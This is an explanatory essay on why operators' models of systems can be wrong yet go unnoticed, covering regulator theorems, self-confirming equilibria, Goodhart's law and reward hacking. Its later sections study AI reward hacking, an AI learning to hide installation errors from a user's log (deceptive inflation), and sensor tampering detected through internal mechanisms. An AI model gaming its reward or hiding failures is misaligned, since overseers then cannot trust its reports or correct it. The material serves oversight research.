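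The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Such a regulator could always do better by choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall, which makes the outcomes less spread out. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator gets the usual outcome in two of them and, in the third, tosses a coin to choose between a response that gives it and one that doesn't. The usual outcome then occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that gives the usual outcome, the entropy is zero.

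So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy always gets the same outcome in the same state. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system. The theorem shows only that the simplest of the best regulators works this way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

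This is a very weak sense of "model". The fixed rule could give the same response in every state, and that response would carry no information about the system. Low entropy is also a strange standard for success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would meet it. And the proof assumes that the regulator sees the exact state of the system, but operators need a model mainly to work out that state from limited readings.

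John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning. He repaired the theorem in stages, first replacing the aim of low entropy with the more familiar one of maximising expected utility, and giving the regulator only some data about the system. The data then affect the best response only through the probabilities they imply for each state. A regulator could therefore calculate those probabilities, discard the data and do just as well. But this does not prove that it calculates them internally, since another process might produce the same responses.

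Wentworth added a second step to show that a regulator must keep a model. The regulator receives some data, stores part of it, and is given its task only later. Suppose an engineer reads the levels of two water tanks and leaves a note for a colleague who will not see the readings. The note can be one word if the colleague only has to say whether the tanks hold more than 90 litres between them. But if the colleague may have to answer any question about either tank, the note has to record everything the engineer learned about both levels.

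Wentworth's condition is that the possible tasks must be varied enough that, for any two different sets of beliefs about the system, the best response differs in at least one task. If this holds, the shortest note that still allows the best performance contains exactly the probabilities that the data imply. The proof establishes what information the regulator must store, but not that the parts of the stored model resemble the parts of the system.

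Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment always stay within a set of good states. The paper proves that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors respond.

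These beliefs can be trivial. A heater stuck on low is a good regulator of a room that never leaves the range of 19 to 25°C, and an observer can interpret the heater as believing only that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues use such trivial beliefs to resolve the apparent counterexamples. They stress that the beliefs are partly the observer's choice, since another observer could attribute different ones to the same agent. Their theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

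Their result means that how well someone controls a system is a poor guide to how well they understand it. A supervisor who has kept a plant within its limits for years may have a detailed model of it, or the plant may seldom require one.

### What capable agents must have learned

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Someone who knows the agent's decisions under all these changes can work out the exact causal model if the decisions are always the best possible, or an approximate one if they are only close to the best.

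This is consistent with the finding of Bellot, Richens and Everitt that an agent's next choice cannot always be predicted from its past behaviour, because their two medical AIs had behaved identically in only one environment. In the new conditions, at most one of them could have chosen the better treatment. Good performance in both environments would have required the right model, or at least one that was right about which treatment worked better.

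In 2025, Richens and colleagues extended the argument to agents that pursue goals over many steps. They showed that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract the model from its choices. For example, suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts, and an agent can choose between two goals for the next ten attempts. A capable agent will choose "more than six openings" over "six or fewer", because it has a 65 per cent chance of success. But it will choose "seven or fewer" over "more than seven", because that has a 62 per cent chance. An observer can infer from this switch that the agent puts the door's chance of opening at about 70 per cent. Longer goals allow a more precise estimate. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model.

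The theorems assume a level of performance that few human operators have had a chance to demonstrate. The crew at Three Mile Island would have needed a model that included steam displacing water to perform as well with a valve stuck open as in normal running. Their ordinary shifts did not require such a model, so performing well on them was no evidence that the crew had one.

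## Why an operator with a wrong causal model may never be surprised

An operator with a wrong causal model may never be surprised, because operators check only some of what their models imply. Every prediction they check can turn out to be correct even though the model is wrong about what their actions do.

### The dieter's dilemma

*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Ran Spiegler, 2017) gives the example of a man deciding whether to take a dietary supplement. The supplement has no effect on health, and half of all people are healthy whether or not they take it. But it does affect the level of a chemical in the blood, which is abnormal only in unhealthy people who do not take the supplement.

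Suppose 50 of 100 people take it. There are then 25 healthy takers, 25 unhealthy takers, 25 healthy non-takers and 25 unhealthy non-takers. Only the unhealthy non-takers have an abnormal level.

The man believes that the supplement affects the level of the chemical and that the chemical affects health. He checks each step against the data and finds a real correlation in both. Everyone who takes the supplement has a normal level, compared with half of those who do not. Of the 75 people with a normal level, 50 (67 per cent) are healthy, while nobody with an abnormal level is. From these correlations he infers that people have a 67 per cent chance of being healthy if they take the supplement and a 33 per cent chance if they do not, but the true figure is 50 per cent in both cases.

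An operator might believe that a chemical affects health, when in fact health affects the chemical. His forecasts are still correct on average. Half the people take a supplement that affects the chemical, so his forecasts average 50 per cent, and half the people are indeed healthy. To find his error, he would have to compare the health of people who take the supplement with the health of those who don't.

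Spiegler suggests two reasons why the person taking the supplement might not compare health with and without it. His model leads him to check some correlations and not others, and health data may be hard to get, so he uses the chemical as a substitute. Someone who believed that the supplement acted directly on health would make the comparison routinely and, with enough data, would see no effect.

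The supplement's apparent benefit also shrinks as more people take it. If only 10 per cent took it, people reasoning the same way would conclude that it raises the chance of good health by 45 percentage points. If 90 per cent took it, they would conclude that it raises the chance by 26 points. In Spiegler's model, use settles at the level where the apparent benefit equals the cost. If the supplement costs people a third of what good health is worth to them, half of them take it, although it does not improve their health.

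### When average forecasts give a wrong model away

In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* (2019), Spiegler worked out which wrong causal models always produce forecasts that are right on average. He represents a causal model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A person fits the model to unlimited data, observes one variable and forecasts the others.

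According to his theorem, the average forecast of every variable is correct for all possible data if and only if the diagram has an arrow between any two variables that the person thinks directly cause a third. The dieter's diagram meets this condition because no variable in it has two causes.

The proof uses the fact that any diagram meeting the condition gets the overall frequency of each variable's values right, even if it is wrong about how the variables vary together. The person's forecasts, averaged over everything he might observe, therefore match the correct frequencies. A diagram that leaves two causes of the same effect unlinked treats them as independent, and if they are not, it can get the frequency of that effect wrong.

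For example, suppose that two pumps are wired together, so that both run half the time and neither runs otherwise. The operator thinks they switch on and off independently. A light is on whenever at least one pump is running. When the operator sees the light on, there seem to be three equally likely possibilities (the first pump, the second or both), so the second pump seems to have a 67 per cent chance of running. When the light is off, the chance is zero. The light is on half the time, so the operator's forecasts average 33 per cent, but the second pump runs 50 per cent of the time. A simple tally of its running hours would show that something was wrong. (Spiegler uses a slightly longer example with the same numbers.)

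A diagram that fails the condition does not always produce such a bias. For example, if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, average forecasts are correct whatever the diagram. The theorem covers only averages. The dieter's forecast is 17 points too high for takers and 17 points too low for non-takers, so he would see the error if he scored the two groups separately.

### Actions that produce their own evidence

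The dieter could find his error in existing data, but other operators lack such data because their own decisions determine what they observe. For example, a plant manager may wrongly believe that a pump will fail above 80 per cent of full speed. If the manager therefore never runs it faster, he or she will never see evidence against the belief.

In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about the results of the actions people actually take, but they may be wrong about the results of other actions. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed the concept in 1993.

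*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends the idea to people whose models exclude the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, people again do what is best given their beliefs, but a belief need only fit the data at least as well as any other the model allows. Fit is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and its probability under the belief. Each action is weighted by how often the person takes it, so an action that nobody takes does not affect the fit. Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium always exists in the finite settings they study, and that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles at one.

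In one example, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, but neither has any effect, and each performance is independent of the last. If he praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, praised students do worse next time by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, and criticised students do better by the same amount, because more ordinary performances tend to follow extreme ones. The instructor's model does not include this effect, so he concludes that criticism works and praise backfires.

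He therefore becomes stricter, which makes criticism look even more effective than praise. If he praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average, the fall after praise grows to 1.5 standard deviations and the improvement after criticism shrinks to 0.3, so the apparent advantage of criticism rises from 1.6 to 1.8. His forecasts are correct on average after both praise and criticism.

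In some Berk–Nash equilibria, however, the forecasts are plainly wrong. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. She doesn't consider the true demand curve possible. In equilibrium, she expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, so both prices seem to bring in the same revenue, and she charges the high price once in 36 periods. Each time she does, her sales are nearly five standard deviations below her forecast. A real seller would presumably begin to doubt her model, but the equilibrium describes what a seller will believe if she never doubts it.

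### The case of inflation policy

Inflation in the United States was low in the late 1950s and early 1960s, rose into the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s under Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. In *The conquest of American inflation*, Thomas Sargent considered explanations based on what policymakers believed about the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher.

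Esponda and Pouzo adapt a simple example from Sargent's work to show how a government can misread the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is normally 6 per cent, and that each percentage point of inflation above what the public expects lowers it by half a point. The government thinks that inflation lowers unemployment whether or not the public expects it. It wants both to be low, so it minimises the sum of their squares.

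In equilibrium, the government aims for 3 per cent inflation, the public expects 3 per cent, and unemployment averages 6 per cent. Random shocks push inflation a little above or below 3 per cent, and unemployment moves by half as much in the opposite direction, just as the government's model predicts. The government calculates that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 7.5 per cent, which is what would happen if the cut surprised the public. But once people expected zero inflation, unemployment would return to 6 per cent. The government never observes this because it never keeps inflation at zero for long enough.

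Sargent (2008) argued that in a self-confirming equilibrium, a government can keep basing its policy on a wrong model because the model fits past data. In the simple version, though, correcting the model would not by itself change the policy. Esponda and Pouzo show that a government that understood the role of surprise, but took the public's expectations as given, would also choose 3 per cent inflation. It would do better only if it could convince the public in advance that it would keep inflation at zero.

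If the government's beliefs confirm themselves, it is not obvious why inflation came down. Sargent, Williams and Zha argue in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* that the authorities kept re-estimating the Phillips curve. On their account, shocks in the 1970s led the authorities to misjudge the trade-off, which caused a sharp rise in inflation, but by the 1980s their beliefs had changed enough to account for Volcker's disinflation. If the authorities had assumed that the curve's coefficients never changed, their estimates would have converged to a self-confirming equilibrium. Their model would then have described inflation and unemployment correctly even though it left out expected inflation, because past values and a constant term can substitute for it.

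Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* attributes the episode to different mistakes, namely that policymakers underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. In his model, the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation, so the high inflation of the 1970s was a departure from it. Both studies estimate policymakers' beliefs by fitting a model to economic data, and both report that their model can account for the rise and fall of inflation. The episode is therefore good evidence that mistaken beliefs contributed, but weaker evidence about which ones. In 2025, Sargent and Williams applied similar tools to the inflation of the 2020s, as QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* describes.

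### Which errors people notice

People also overlook errors when they have all the data they need to detect them. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains this by assuming that people pay attention only to data that could improve their decisions if their model were correct. An error is stable if those data never make the wrong model look overwhelmingly less likely than the right one.

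Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' main example is a patient who often takes a cold medicine. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it, but she is certain that only a fifth do without it. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and learns that half clear up quickly. She credits the medicine with the 30-percentage-point difference. She sees no reason to keep track of untreated colds, because she thinks she already knows what she would find. To rule out a lack of data as the reason for her error, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues let her also observe an acquaintance who makes the opposite choice each time.

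Someone who wrongly believes that a remedy cures colds might discover her mistake if she were less sure how many colds clear up quickly without it. Suppose she thought the share was either an eighth or a quarter, and her decision depended on which it was. She would then track untreated colds as well as treated ones, and discover that neither figure was close. A false cure for baldness is easier to catch because baldness, unlike a cold, does not go away on its own.

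This reasoning explains why categories that are too coarse tend to last longer than categories that are too fine. A doctor who thinks only about total cholesterol has no reason to record which kind a drug lowers, but one who wrongly suspects that the drug works better in left-handed patients will record who is left-handed and eventually see that it makes no difference. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that models which leave out a relevant signal or a possible outcome can be stable whatever the person's goals, at least when the choice stays the same from one period to the next. Models with too many distinctions can also persist, but a person with certain goals will discover the error, unless they are already sure of the answers.

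How much harm an error does has little to do with whether people notice it, because they decide what to ignore based on how useful they think the information is, rather than how useful it really is. The economist Steven Levitt studied a bagel seller, himself trained as an economist, who set reasonable quantities but consistently charged the wrong prices. Levitt attributed this to limited feedback. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reply that Levitt found the mistake in the seller's own records, so the seller must have had the data but not looked at it. In their model, a seller who tracks profits will notice if he misjudges demand at the price he charges, but may never notice if he misjudges it at another price. They also cite seaweed farmers in Indonesia who overlooked the importance of pod size.

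An outsider can help even without knowing more than the insider. Suppose a shop owner correctly believes that demand is low but is wrong about how customers respond to price. She hires a consultant who has the same wrong idea about prices and doesn't know whether demand is high or low. To find out, the consultant follows sales closely and sees that they match neither possibility. The owner never makes this check because she already knows that demand is low. An experiment by Esponda and colleagues in 2022 found a similar effect. People solved the same prediction problem repeatedly, with plenty of feedback, and those who were told some of the underlying probabilities in advance were less likely to correct their mistakes than those who had to learn them.

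Delegation has the opposite effect. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues imagine a ride-share company whose customers react much more strongly to a rise from $14.99 to $15.00 than to other one-cent rises. The company's pricing algorithm assumes that demand changes smoothly. Managers who set prices themselves would have to study demand and might notice the jump, but managers who follow the algorithm need only remember to use it. More generally, any wrong model can be stable if a person can delegate decisions to someone or something that carries out the strategy that would be best if the model were true. The person then never learns that the model is wrong, even with a complete archive of past data, because they see no reason to look at it.

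### Doubt and outside criticism

These results depend on the person giving no weight to the true model. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that a person who gave it even a tiny chance of being right would eventually notice the error. But they also assume that the person attends fully to anything that might be useful. They regard the two extreme assumptions as a simple way to represent people for whom attention takes a little effort and who completely neglect an alternative.

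*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that an error can last without this assumption when the learner sees only the results of its own actions. One example is an advertiser whose sales equal a baseline plus a return on each unit of advertising, with random variation. The advertiser knows that sales take this form, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and gives some weight to every possible baseline and return.

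Suppose an advertiser's baseline sales and its return per unit of spending are both really 10, and costs are such that it should spend an amount equal to the return. If it believes the return is 8 and the baseline is 26, it spends 8 and expects sales of 26 + (8 × 8), or 90. Actual sales average 10 + (10 × 8), which is also 90. Only a different level of spending would reveal the error. The advertiser changes its spending as its beliefs change, but a small change in belief leads to a small change in spending, which provides even less information. These changes shrink so fast that the total information stays finite.

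Kaji and colleagues prove that a large class of smooth decision rules leads to permanently wrong beliefs in this way for almost every true baseline and return. In a simulation, they gave 2,000 advertisers the same initial beliefs, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, 56 per cent overestimated the baseline and 44 per cent underestimated it. The result covers automated systems, including AI agents that maximise a separate objective in each period. It may not hold for a rule that chooses actions whose predicted outcome hits a target. Under one such rule, a learner whose initial beliefs are close to the truth almost always learns it fully, because its adjustments shrink more slowly.

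Their model is linear and its environment never changes. They note that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the conclusion. An operator who continued to try something slightly wrong-looking from time to time, such as spending 12 when 8 seems best, would also get the missing information.

A critic who proposes a better model will not necessarily persuade the operator. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Cuimin Ba, 2021) studies when a wrong model persists against a competing one. If the operator is in a self-confirming equilibrium, the current model predicts the results of the actions taken as well as the true model does, so the critic needs data from other actions. Even when those data exist, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues expect that describing the correct model may have little effect, because the listener sees no reason to check it. They recommend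 choosing evidence that seems relevant under the listener's existing beliefs, or giving the listener a reason to look. For example, a patient who does not realise how often he forgets his pills is more likely to find out if his doctor rewards him for both keeping a diary and reviewing it, because the diary would make no difference if he never reread it.

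## When the instructions and the checks rely on the same imperfect measure

An operator can look for an execution gap by comparing what the system did with its instructions. A specification gap is harder to see because the operator has to compare what the system did with what they wanted, which they may never have written down or measured.

Suppose a company wants its call centre to solve customers' problems quickly. It tells the staff to keep calls under five minutes on average, and managers watch a dashboard that shows the average. If staff ignore the instruction and calls last eight minutes, the dashboard shows it. If they obey by hanging up on difficult callers, it might read four and a half minutes, just as it would if they had become better at solving problems. A system that reaches its target always produces a good reading on the measure that defines the target, so the reading gives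 the managers no evidence about whether the target was right. (Hospitals had this problem with an algorithm that used patients' health costs as a proxy for their needs.)

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, both in the 1990s.

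*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the processes covered by the law into four kinds. The regressional kind comes from noise. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, and the two vary equally. People who score 30 points above average will be only about 15 points above average in ability. This happens with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless, since high scorers are still better than average and an operator can allow for the difference.

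In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge might be accurate up to its design limit but read too low in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this is harder to anticipate than the effect of noise, because the change can be sharp.

The causal kind occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model, a program trained to predict how people will rate an AI's answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to give long answers high scores. Selecting for the score then produces longer answers that are no better.

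The adversarial kind involves other people or systems with their own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. Donald Campbell, who arguably made the point before Goodhart, warned that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of a proxy that works until someone optimises it hard. A language model responds to a question with a good answer 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 49 per cent and a trick answer 2 per cent. The true acceptability of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In ordinary use the score looks excellent, because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88.

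Now suppose the operator has the model write several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers written per question | Average score of the answer kept | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The average score rises in every row of the table. Acceptability also rises at first, so an audit at four answers per question would have supported the operator's confidence in the score. By twenty answers, the operator keeps a trick answer a third of the time, and acceptability is slightly lower than it would be with no selection.

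The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how often the measure is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails, where very large errors are relatively common, make harm more likely.

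### Objectives that leave something out

Many proxies accurately measure some things that matter but omit others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, and because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

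Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and that none of the four can fall below zero. The designers tell it to maximise revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. On the way it may pass through a state with all four at 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. The designers' dashboard shows revenue plus engagement rising from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

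Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising such an objective settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. They also give the exact condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If it holds, the system will end up below any given level of value, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the designers include and whatever route the system takes. The condition holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses, and both value and resource use add up across attributes.

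The paper considers two remedies. The system could leave unchanged every attribute the objective omits, but that is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. Or a person could update the objective regularly, always including whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the system moves slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources. But it assumes the person sees the full state of the world at each update, and an operator who could do that would already have noticed the gap in the specification.

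In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an AI with the right limits on its abilities produces valuable results. So an operator who has used an objective successfully with one system has only weak evidence that it will be safe with a more capable one.

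### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy gives poor results by the true standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower by the true standard. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy score can never lower the true score.

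"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable, because the one omitted room is never worth more than a room that counts. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

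Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, scores 1 a day on the proxy and has a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of actions is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score (unless the true reward is itself constant). Random policies can trade one outcome against another in any proportion, so any disagreement about the relative worth of outcomes will reverse the order of some pair of policies. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable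 proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The definition is probably too strict to guide practice, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable because of pairs that a system might never encounter. For example, they think it very unlikely that an agent would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking.

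Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The flawed score for the language model's three answers fits this definition, since full optimisation makes the model produce the trick every time and lowers acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this by training a system against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of just one. The operator still has to measure the true reward in some other way to find out whether hacking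 has occurred.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a 2017 experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watched it on video, and their approval was both the AI's target and the measure of its success. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

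*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of training with an evaluator who sees part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and tends to prefer the behaviour that seems more valuable given those beliefs. In this model, with unlimited comparisons, the AI learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

The apparent value of any policy is its true value, plus the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If the AI learns a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, that policy must cause larger overestimates than the best one, smaller underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". Their theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

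Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. Suppose the installation works half the time. The user values a success at 10 points, a failure with an error message at −2, and a hidden failure at −6. Leaving errors visible is then worth 4 points on average, and hiding them is worth 2. When the log contains nothing about the software, the user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried to install the software, which would be worth 0. The user therefore values such a log at −0.6 on average. This makes hiding errors appear to be worth 4.7, so the AI learns to hide them. It would learn to leave them visible if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above one in three. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the AI's behaviour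 switched exactly where Lang and colleagues had calculated it would.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but a sceptical user takes an empty log to mean that the AI skipped the installation, so the AI learns to print a long record that the user would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

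All of this can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but only if the evaluator is unsure how the AI behaves. An evaluator who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects could work out its true value without reading the log.

### What the evaluator's beliefs leave open

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could credit the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator had in mind. Lang and Forré suggest describing these beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the AI grasped a ball, because nobody forms beliefs about every detail of what an AI did.

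Suppose the evaluator of the robot hand cares about two features. Grasping the ball is worth *g* points and blocking the camera is worth *b*. The evaluator watches one video, in which the hand blocks the camera but does not touch the ball. The evaluator believes the hand has grasped the ball and is not blocking the camera, and gives it 10 points.

Ordinary training would credit the 10 points to what actually happened and set *b* to 10. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs would write the rating as 1 × *g* + 0 × *b* = 10 and correctly infer that *g* is 10, but it would learn nothing about *b*. The rating would be the same if *b* were −20 or +20, so more ratings of the same video would not help. A system that assumed *b* was +20 would try to block the camera.

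A second video might solve this problem. If a camera at the side showed the evaluator that the hand was blocking the first camera, and the evaluator gave −20 points, the learner would know both values, and the evaluator's mistake about the first video would do no harm.

Lang and Forré give a general formula for what remains unsettled, which they call the ambiguity:

Ambiguity = **Λ**(ker(**E**) ∩ *V*).

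Here **E** uses the evaluator's beliefs to turn the values of the features into ratings. Its kernel, ker(**E**), is the set of changes to those values that leave every rating the same, so the feedback cannot settle these differences. *V* contains the values that prior knowledge allows, and **Λ** turns them into the worth of what the AI really does. With one video, the kernel contains every change to *b* alone. If the developer already knew that *b* was −2 times *g*, *V* would rule those changes out and one video would be enough.

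In another of their examples, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them, so the ratings are consistent with a reward for security holes. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator spots a hole removes the ambiguity.

The main difficulty is that developers do not know what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of those beliefs is sufficient if it can represent everything the true model can, though it may leave more ambiguity. Their preliminary proposal is for developers to build such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. Even exact knowledge of evaluators' beliefs may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so a learner with a perfect model of the user could still end up hiding them.

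### Looking for tampering inside the system

Another approach is to study the AI's internal representations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers an AI that predicts what a set of sensors will show after each possible action. An operator who picks the action with the best predicted readings may pick one that tampers with the sensors.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* proposes looking for a difference in how the AI arrives at its predictions. The predicted sensor readings normally agree because the sensors all reflect the same real events, but after tampering they agree because someone designed the false readings to match. If these two mechanisms look different inside the AI, an operator could reject any prediction that comes from an unfamiliar mechanism, even without having seen an example of tampering.

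The post also describes how this could fail, using a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one picks a smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n* and divides by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers soon fail, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *a* because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself. The test does not distinguish between these two mechanisms, so someone who used it to search for primes with a rare extra property might find only non-primes like 561.

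Better tests exist. One uses the fact that if a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by an odd prime, the number itself must leave a remainder of 1 or −1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. The author knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms could not be told apart efficiently. But mathematicians had the weaker test for many years before they found better ones in the 1970s, and an AI's training might likewise produce a good predictor without producing any way to recognise tampering.

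The claim is that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished. The author guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If there is no efficient way to recognise tampering, training the AI to answer questions honestly would not help, because the AI could not learn the answer. Inspecting its internal workings would fail for the same reason. The author still thought operators might be able to manage the problem for a long time, possibly even with AI systems somewhat more capable than people.

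In 2024, Lang and colleagues wrote that the wider problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows about unobserved events was unsolved. In November 2026, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues) still described reliable oversight of increasingly capable agents as an open problem. It proposed giving a second AI the full record of an agent's actions. In theory, the agent then has nothing to gain from deception if penalties are large enough and errors in checking its reports are small. This does not require interpreting the agent's internal workings, but it depends on a record that the agent cannot falsify.

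### Independent measures and spot checks

Operators may be able to find most specification gaps by more ordinary means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the final system with separate human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests rather than rely on a high reward-model score. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, in practice, some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues, who are more worried about the future, agree that most known examples are benign and that changing the objective typically fixes them.

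The example of the three answers supports this view. Before optimisation, only 2 per cent of answers are tricks, so a careful reader of ten random answers has an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. When the operator keeps only the highest-scoring of every twenty answers, a third of those kept are tricks, and the chance rises to 98 per cent. Optimising the flawed score makes the trick more harmful but also much easier to find. Spot checks therefore need to sample the system's output after optimisation, because a proxy that passed its tests beforehand may have failed since.

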